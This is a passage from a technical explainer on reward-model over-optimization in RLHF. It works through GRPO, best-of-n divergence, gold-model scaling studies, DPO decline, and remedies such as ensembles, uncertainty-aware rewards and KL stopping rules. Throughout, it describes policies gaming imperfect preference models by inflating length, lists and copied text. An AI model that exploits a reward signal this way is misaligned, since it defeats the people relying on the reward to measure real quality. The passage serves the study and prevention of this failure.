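Clipping slows the policy's changes but doesn't stop them from accumulating. Ten rounds that each raise a token's probability by 20% multiply it by about six. The KL penalty restrains the policy's total distance from the starting model.

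### GRPO

The value function is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so it takes up a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

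A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to a prompt receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update uses the same clipped objective as PPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often needs many more answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

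The standard version of GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the objective instead of from each answer's reward. Some recent work drops the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics problems that a program can check.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Answers that earn 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 have the same advantages as the four above, although people would be nearly indifferent between them. Removing the scale should help with the slow learning that Razin and colleagues found when scores are close together, but it can amplify noise. For the same reason, dividing all the scores by a temperature has no effect on GRPO when the KL penalty is in the objective.

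### How far best-of-n sampling moves

The answers that best-of-n sampling selects are distributed differently from the model's ordinary answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions has a simple formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, take from Stiennon and colleagues:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the probability that a random answer from the model scores lower than a given answer. Best-of-n selects the given answer only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the method makes the answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With n = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers.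 If no two answers tie, log u averages −1/n over those answers, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences.

### Why the score grows with the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues found that the preference score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. The café from the first section, which served soup on half of all days, shows where the square root comes from. If the new cook serves soup on 60% of days, the divergence from the old habit is 0.020 nats. If she serves it on 70%, the divergence is 0.082 nats. The second change is twice as large, so customers who like soup gain twice as much, but the divergence is about four times as large.

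The same holds for any small change to a policy. The KL divergence starts at zero and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its curve is flat, and first grows with the square of the change. The starting model was not trained to maximize the preference score, so the score first grows in direct proportion to the change. The gain in score is therefore proportional to √KL.

We can also work out the constant. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(t × s), where s is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If t is small and the scores have a standard deviation of σ under the starting model, the average score rises by about tσ², and the divergence is about t²σ²/2. Eliminating t gives

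gain ≈ σ × √(2 × KL)

For normally distributed scores, this relationship is exact at any distance. If σ is 1, a gain of 2 points requires 2 nats, a gain of 4 points requires 8, and a gain of 6 points requires 18.

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed in the region where the small-change argument holds. They speculated that training in this region mainly concentrates the policy on things it could already do, and that the line might be an upper limit on the reward. The curves for policies of different sizes trained with the same preference model were also roughly parallel. If that held in general, a team could train a small policy and predict how much a large one would improve. But they would be predicting the preference score, which can keep climbing along the line after people stop seeing any improvement.

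### Training on one preference model and watching another

Repeated human comparisons during training are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper check for over-optimization. They split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other scored the same answers without influencing the training. Because the second model had learned from different comparisons, the policy could not raise that model's scores by exploiting quirks in the first half of the data.

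The team trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the same 52-billion-parameter preference model rewarded all the policies. In another, each policy had a preference model of its own size. Before comparing scores from two preference models, they subtracted each model's average score on several thousand other answers, since a score has no meaning on its own.

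The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the model that supplied the reward gave the higher score. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

A gap between the scores means that part of the measured gain is not real. The second score may still be rising, though, so a gap alone does not show over-optimization. The runs also limited answers to 32 tokens, about two sentences, which leaves a policy little room to learn tricks such as padding.

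Worse, the test can't detect a fault that both models share. If workers throughout the dataset tended to choose confident answers without checking them, both models would learn to reward confidence, and both scores would rise as the policy became more confidently wrong. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that correlated failures make the test inconclusive. The test can reveal one kind of problem, but a team shouldn't treat a passing result as evidence that people would agree with the scores.

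### Predicted and actual gains with crowdworkers

To evaluate their final models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with pairs of snapshots from different points in training and choose between their answers. The team converted both these choices and the preference scores recorded during training into Elo ratings. The policy improved significantly according to the crowdworkers, but much less than the preference scores had predicted.

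There were three possible reasons. First, the conversations differed. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworker test the two snapshots had written all the earlier replies too. Second, preferences among the snapshots may not fit on one scale. Third, the preference model may have been wrong about the policy's answers.

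To separate these causes, the team applied the preference model to the conversations from the crowdworker test. The predicted gains shrank, and the researchers concluded that the shift in conversations explained "a significant proportion" of the gap. They then recalculated the Elo ratings using only the preference model's choice in each comparison, ignoring the sizes of its scores. This made little difference, so the problem of fitting preferences on one scale was probably minor. The rest of the gap most likely came from misjudgements by the preference model.

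Teams can misjudge progress when they test a policy on conversations unlike those it would have with users, which accounted for much of the preference model's apparent failure here. An average score can also hide when training has gone too far on one aim and not far enough on another, as happened with harmlessness and helpfulness earlier in the same project.

### Gold models in place of people

Tracing the whole course of over-optimization requires accurate measurements at many points, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced people with a gold model, a fixed preference model whose scores count as the truth. They used the 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then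 optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small proxy imitating a large gold model is meant to resemble a large preference model imitating people.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the gain in gold score:

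best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

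Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d. The table uses invented constants, with β = 0.2 for both methods, α = 1 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence in nats | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
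|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | – | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | – | 1.39 |
| 400 | – | 0.02 |

Best-of-n reaches its peak here with about 1,400 answers per prompt. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion answers, so those cells are empty. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement and to do the same damage. A safe divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

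Larger proxies delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and β fell steadily as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training for one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially.

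The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

At any given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than policies trained without one, but the same gold score. The penalty kept the policy from drifting further but had no other visible benefit, so stopping the training early would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits the later experience of Wang and colleagues, who trained Nemotron-Cascade without any KL penalty.

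### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Part of the shortfall in quality needs no explanation beyond noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent random error. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then partly the best answers and partly those with the luckiest errors. Gao and colleagues show that if both quantities are normally distributed, the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

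variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of error)

If the proxy's error has the same variance as the gold score, a proxy gain of 4 points brings a real gain of 2. If the error has a quarter of that variance, the real gain is 3.2.

With this kind of noise, however, more optimization always raises the gold score, though more slowly than the proxy score. The gold score fell in the experiments, so the errors must have behaved differently. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimized answers became unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length stops helping. On this reading, noise reduces the initial slope α, and unfamiliar answers cause most of β. The steady fall in β as proxies get larger would then mean that larger preference models are more reliable on unfamiliar text.

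The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts, and scores on a single prompt can change erratically. One prompt in the experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct. Of 100, it scored a muddled sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

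### Direct preference optimization goes too far as well

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate preference model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues still found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL restraint. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

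For all three methods, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. When this movement was only weakly restrained, the policy often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest declined less and, with IPO, showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they can't establish the exact shape of the curve.

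Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training objective that leaves too much undetermined. Suppose a policy gives the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt 10% probability each, and training lowers these to 5% and 0.5%. The loss improves because the chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But 14.5% of the probability has moved to other answers, and if no comparison includes them, nothing in the data determines whether they are good. In the experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the chosen answers became less likely, so a drop in their probability isn't a reliable sign of trouble.

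Ordinary training statistics didn't show when optimization had gone too far. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy as an implicit preference model had little or no relation to its win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### What ten times as much data buys

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, meaning the largest divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

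√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits how much the policy can improve. If K is much smaller than log M, the policy stops before it has used all the information in the comparisons. If K is much larger, the extra freedom brings no further gain and, with an imperfect preference model, risks over-optimization.

The proof treats alignment as a selection problem. Each possible answer has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting model's choice of answer does not depend on these scores. The proof uses two separate arguments to bound the gain.

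First, a policy that stays within a budget of K nats from a blind choice has an average gain of at most σ√(2K). This is the same expression as in the small-change calculation above, and it confirms the guess by Bai and colleagues about an upper limit, at least under these assumptions.

The second argument is that the amount of data limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The full formula also includes the share of answers relevant to any one prompt, which lowers the limit.

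To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a small set of answers. With 20,000 comparisons, they can rank 200 answers completely, whereas the upper limit allows for information about 40,000. The logarithm of 40,000 is twice that of 200, so with many comparisons the guaranteed gain and the upper limit differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy.

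In this construction, the gold score never falls. The ideal preference model gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, so an answer about which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score, never a high one. Real preference models can give unfamiliar answers high scores, which is why their gold-score curves turn down.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labeled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed to chatbots, for up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained ten versions of the smallest proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each version then chose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

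For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The returns to data clearly diminish very fast, but the exact form is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) when simulated noise made a third of the labels wrong. With noise-free labels, √(log M) was the better fit for the two larger proxies.

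The design also ties the number of comparisons to the number of prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. The results therefore measure the gain from adding prompts, and adding more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), and the KL budget isn't the constraint, ten times as much data buys the following:

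| Comparisons | Increase in gain |
|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 15% |
| From 10,000 to 100,000 | 12% |
| From 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10% |

A team would need a trillion comparisons to double the gain it gets from 1,000. The percentages are approximate because the lines fitted in the experiment also include a constant. The theory implies that the KL budget should grow by only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

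### From gold models to people

A proxy may fail to match the gold model, the gold model may fail to match people's choices, and people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Experiments with gold models cover only the first of these problems. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend.

The gold model scored the riddle's pothole answer 0.55 and its sponge answer 0.48, so a chart of the gold score shows a change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

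A gold model's accuracy on human choices doesn't fully show how well it substitutes for human judgment. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of held-out human choices, which the paper presents as a sign of high correlation with human preferences. People disagree with one another often enough that this could be close to the best possible result. But the gold model could still have a systematic fault that the accuracy figure doesn't reveal, and optimization tends to exploit such faults. The accuracy was also measured on ordinary answers, so it reveals little about how the gold model judges heavily optimized ones.

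Two features of these experiments probably make preference models look more robust than they would be with human judges. The gold and proxy models are both language models trained on similar text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues even used the same architecture for both. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent in most of the experiments, while human labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues added simulated noise but left tests with human preferences to future work. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

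The general pattern is more likely than the specific numbers to hold in other setups. The same rise and fall appears with best-of-n sampling, PPO and DPO, and with either a preference model or GPT-4 as the judge. Where the peak falls depends on the method, the preference model and the judge, so a team can't use someone else's chart to choose a safe KL divergence.

Bai and colleagues describe the rigorous alternative, which is to save snapshots throughout training and have people compare them. Quality changes roughly with the square root of the divergence, so the snapshots can sensibly be spaced evenly in the square root, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. If people compare each snapshot with the starting model 1,000 times, a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% is about 2.3 standard errors, just enough to detect. Detecting smaller declines would take many more comparisons and may not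 be worth the expense. In the illustrative table, reinforcement learning achieves 94% of its maximum gain at both 25 and 100 nats, so a team that stops somewhat before or after the peak loses little.

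## Reducing over-optimization

Stopping training near the peak in answer quality limits the damage from over-optimization but doesn't raise the peak. Raising it requires a reward that stays accurate for longer during training. To get one, a team can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, combine several preference models, or train a preference model that estimates its own uncertainty.

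| Remedy | Main cost | Who or what judged the resulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | New human labels in every round | Crowdworkers |
| Several preference models | Training them all and scoring every answer with each | Gold models and language models |
| One model with an uncertainty estimate | Little extra computation | Often nobody, because many studies test only the scores |

### Fresh comparisons from the newest policy

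In 2022, Bai and colleagues repeated the training process roughly once a week. They had crowdworkers talk to their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies. The latest policies wrote mostly high-scoring answers, so the new comparisons filled in the upper range of quality, where the earlier data were thin.

Training each new preference model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers helps with unfamiliar answers, which Gao and colleagues suspected were the main cause of over-optimization. For example, if a preference model overrates answers full of caveats, the policy learns to write them. Crowdworkers then choose the plainer alternatives, and the next preference model, trained on those choices, scores caveats lower.

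Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants from the weekly cycle to those trained on the earlier, fixed dataset. But the later assistants were also trained on more data, so the team ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of equal size. One contained only comparisons of the starting model's answers, and the other mixed these with rejection-sampling and online data. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the source of the answers mattered as well as their number. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the online data, because the mixture also included rejection-sampling data.

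The final preference model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base data, 70% from the rejection-sampling data and 67% from the online data. These figures describe one model on three test sets, and the later sets contain better answers that are harder to tell apart. If every pair in a set had the same score gap and the model were perfectly calibrated, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71 points, and the gaps can shrink like this while all the answers improve.

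The lower accuracy could also mean the model had learned too little about the newest answers, since the online set was the smallest of the three. A team can check by testing the previous preference model on the same online comparisons. If the old model gets 62% right and the new one 67%, retraining has helped.

### Combining several preference models

An ensemble is a group of preference models that score the same answer. If their training differs in some way, they may make different mistakes, and disagreement among them is then a warning that a high score is unreliable. A team can average the scores or use a more cautious rule. In this invented example, three preference models score two answers:

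| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.7 | 1.5 |

A has the highest mean score, even though one model scores it very low. Both cautious rules select B instead, which avoids a bad answer if the other two models overrate A but discards the better answer if the third model is wrong about A.

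In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three rules for combining the scores of several preference models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to provide the labels and evaluate the results. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

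With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Preference scores have no natural zero, so these percentages depend on where the gold model's scale puts it. The shapes of the curves are firmer evidence. The gold score didn't start to fall within the range tested with either cautious rule, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

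In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single preference model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its final score. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's five scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy was trained to maximize their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty.

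The benefit of ensembles levelled off at four or five models, and it added to the gains from larger preference models and more data. Coste and colleagues didn't retrain their preference models during optimization, so they didn't test whether ensembles help as much when a team also collects new comparisons.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. Coste and colleagues started all their members from the same pretrained network, which makes shared errors more likely. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of sharing a pretrained network. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each network five times for each task. Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one with summaries of Reddit posts and the other with the helpfulness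 data of Bai and colleagues.

For each task and size, the 25 preference models had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data, but they diverged under optimization. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so comparing their scores was a poor way to catch these errors.

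When the largest preference models picked summaries by best-of-n sampling, an ensemble whose members came from five different pretraining runs beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning won 87.3% of the time, and single models averaged 85.3%. These win rates come from a larger preference model trained on the same human comparisons, so some of its preferences may have matched the ensemble's. Ensembles also did better than single models when rated by PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. But during reinforcement learning, PaLM-2's ratings showed more over-optimization than the larger preference model's did.

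Even the most varied ensembles shared some faults:

- On the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post doubled too.
- In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers.

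Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about familiar answers of similar quality, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward such answers.

They also found less benefit from cautious rules for combining scores. The mean usually performed best or nearly so, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because artificial label noise affects each member somewhat differently, which a cautious rule can detect, while human comparisons contain consistent tendencies that every member learns.

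Together, the two studies support using an ensemble, but neither had people judge the optimized answers. Eisenstein and colleagues at least trained on human choices, so their finding that ensembles leave serious problems unsolved is probably the better guide to practice.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring with five full preference models takes five times as much computation as scoring with one, and most teams lack the resources to pretrain five large networks. Researchers have therefore tried ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three scoring layers to one network with 1.3 billion parameters. In PPO, this design achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models. It needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each separate model.

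However, the scoring layers all read the same hidden states, so they will probably share even more errors than separately fine-tuned models do. A compromise is to give each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable adjustments throughout the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were less vulnerable to reward exploitation than ensembles of scoring layers. It also describes averaging the weights of several trained models into one. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it no longer shows where the original models disagreed.

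Whatever the ensemble's design, its members need a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. If one member adds 5 to every answer's score, taking the minimum will effectively leave that member out. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the loss when the two scores in a comparison don't sum to zero.

### How cautious to be

The choice between the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty has mostly been a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat an answer's score s as uncertain and imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards low scores. The further the adversary moves from the original distribution, measured by KL divergence, the more it pays. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

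cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−s/β))

When β is large, shifting is expensive and the cautious score approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, it approaches the minimum. For the two answers in the example above, the formula gives:

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.60 | A |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.60 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.57 | B |

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues, with the coefficient set by β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one less setting to tune.

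That default can be far too cautious with the KL coefficients that teams use. It multiplies the variance by 50 at the coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, whereas they multiplied it by values such as 0.1 and 0.5. It multiplies the variance by 500 at the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used. The normal approximation also fails when β is small. At β = 0.1, it gives answer A a score of about −6, although none of the three models scored it below 0.2. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the default can be too cautious and note that the two coefficients needn't be equal. They also point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

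The paper is purely theoretical. It also derives an optimistic formula, in which uncertainty raises the score, from a different starting assumption. So uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. The case for caution rests on evidence that policies exploit overestimated scores.

### Estimating uncertainty with one model

A single preference model can also output a score and an estimate of how far off that score might be. This estimate should reflect a lack of relevant training data rather than disagreement among people. For example, people may split evenly on a familiar question about style, and a model can predict that split with little uncertainty.

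*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's scores: an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one language model, an ensemble of adapters, a policy trained by direct preference optimization with parts of its last hidden state randomly switched off, and a Bayesian scoring layer. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. *RewardUQ* counts a choice between two answers as confident if their ranges don't overlap, and rates methods higher for confident choices that are right and lower for confident mistakes.

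The Bayesian layer's weights are uncertain, and each training comparison narrows them down. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, one for accuracy and one for the use of lists, and the training pairs often differ in accuracy but hardly ever in lists. The layer then learns a precise weight for accuracy and an uncertain one for lists. To use invented numbers, one unit of accuracy might add 0.1 to the uncertainty of a score, while one unit of list use might add 1. In principle, such a layer could flag the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all overrated, but only if the network represents lists separately from familiar features.

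The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but no method consistently beat the others. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed improved considerably when that model had already been trained as a preference model. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose networks. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. The comparison didn't include reinforcement learning.

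### Scores built from a few non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the score is computed, aiming to drive the weights of shortcuts such as length towards zero. In an ordinary preference model, the numbers in the hidden state can be negative and can each mix several features. Their model converts the hidden state into a list of non-negative factors, most of which are zero. It multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight and adds up the results to get the score. It treats both factors and weights as uncertain, and training keeps them close to zero unless the comparisons support larger values.

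With a 2-billion-parameter network and 40,000 training comparisons, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on familiar data and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. An ensemble of ordinary preference models scored 69.9% and 65.2% on the same tests. An 8-billion-parameter preference model that was already strong improved much less, from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench. The correlation between score and answer length fell from 0.49 to 0.12 on a set of questions whose wrong answers were deliberately longer.

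Duan and colleagues' results for trained policies are weaker than their paper suggests. They used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter assistants and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models, but the individual scores in their table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the 7.5 comes from two reading and trivia tests. For the other assistant, four of the five competing methods had higher averages by the same calculation.

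This is also the only recent uncertainty study here in which people judged the policy. Two experts compared its answers with the starting model's on 50 requests. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%, with ties on the rest. That lead is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat each request as one observation. The comparison also lacks a policy trained with an ordinary preference model, so the improvement could come from reinforcement learning in general. A best-of-n test with a gold model tests over-optimization more directly. As the divergence grew, the ordinary preference model's choices got worse, while the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold score.

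### Reducing the influence of uncertain scores in GRPO

GRPO can amplify unreliable scores because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 become advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in a group of four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8.0, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0. The high score raises the group's mean to 9.0, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one 1.66.

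Their method, UARM, trains a preference model on quality ratings to predict a range for each answer's rating. It then uses conformal prediction, a technique that adjusts such ranges on held-out data until they contain the true rating as often as intended, in this case 90% of the time. A wide range marks an unreliable score. UARM converts the width into a noise variance for each answer, and subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the scores. What remains is the signal variance, an estimate of the real differences in quality. The new advantage is

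A = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (score − group mean) / √(signal variance)

The scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the previous section show the effect. The noise variances in this table are invented.

| Score | Noise variance | Ordinary advantage | UARM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.07 | −1.13 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.53 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.60 | 0.65 |

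The highest-scoring answer now has much less influence because its score is uncertain. For the four scores close to 1.00, almost any realistic noise would exceed their spread, so all their advantages would shrink to nearly zero.

The formula only partly fixes the failure in Pan and colleagues' example. It greatly reduces the advantage of the answer that scored 20.0, but it still compares every answer with the ordinary group mean of 9.0, so the good answer, which scored 8.0, still has a negative advantage. The conversion from width to noise also seems to overestimate the noise. A 90% range of a normal distribution is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, but the paper divides the width by 1.645, which doubles the estimated standard deviation.

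Pan and colleagues tested how well UARM predicts ratings in the half of the test data where it is most certain. It explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative and 39.5% for an ensemble. On two other datasets it explained 79.4% and 98.5%, compared with 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method also reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but they report no results from a trained policy and leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. The guarantee on the ranges also depends on new answers resembling the held-out data, and the policy's answers stop resembling it as training proceeds.

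### Deciding when to stop

Even with these remedies, training has to stop at some point. The simplest rule is to set a KL budget, which ends training at a chosen divergence. This takes almost no effort to apply, but each team has to find its own value. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same divergence, so a trial with a small policy might give a reasonable first guess. A new trial is needed whenever the preference model changes, including after each round of new comparisons.

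A held-out preference model can be used to detect over-optimization during the current run. Training should stop when the held-out model's score levels off or falls, rather than when it first diverges from the score of the preference model used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the held-out model should be built on a differently pretrained network as well as on different comparisons. Both preference models in Bai and colleagues' split-data test came from networks with the same pretraining data, so the test may have understated over-optimization.

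Simple counts can catch faults that every preference model shares. During training, a team can track features such as lists, length and copied text, and compare them with the answers people preferred in the original data. The growth in these features that Eisenstein and colleagues found would be obvious on a chart. If, for example, half of all answers contain lists but only 8% of the preferred ones did, someone should read a sample.

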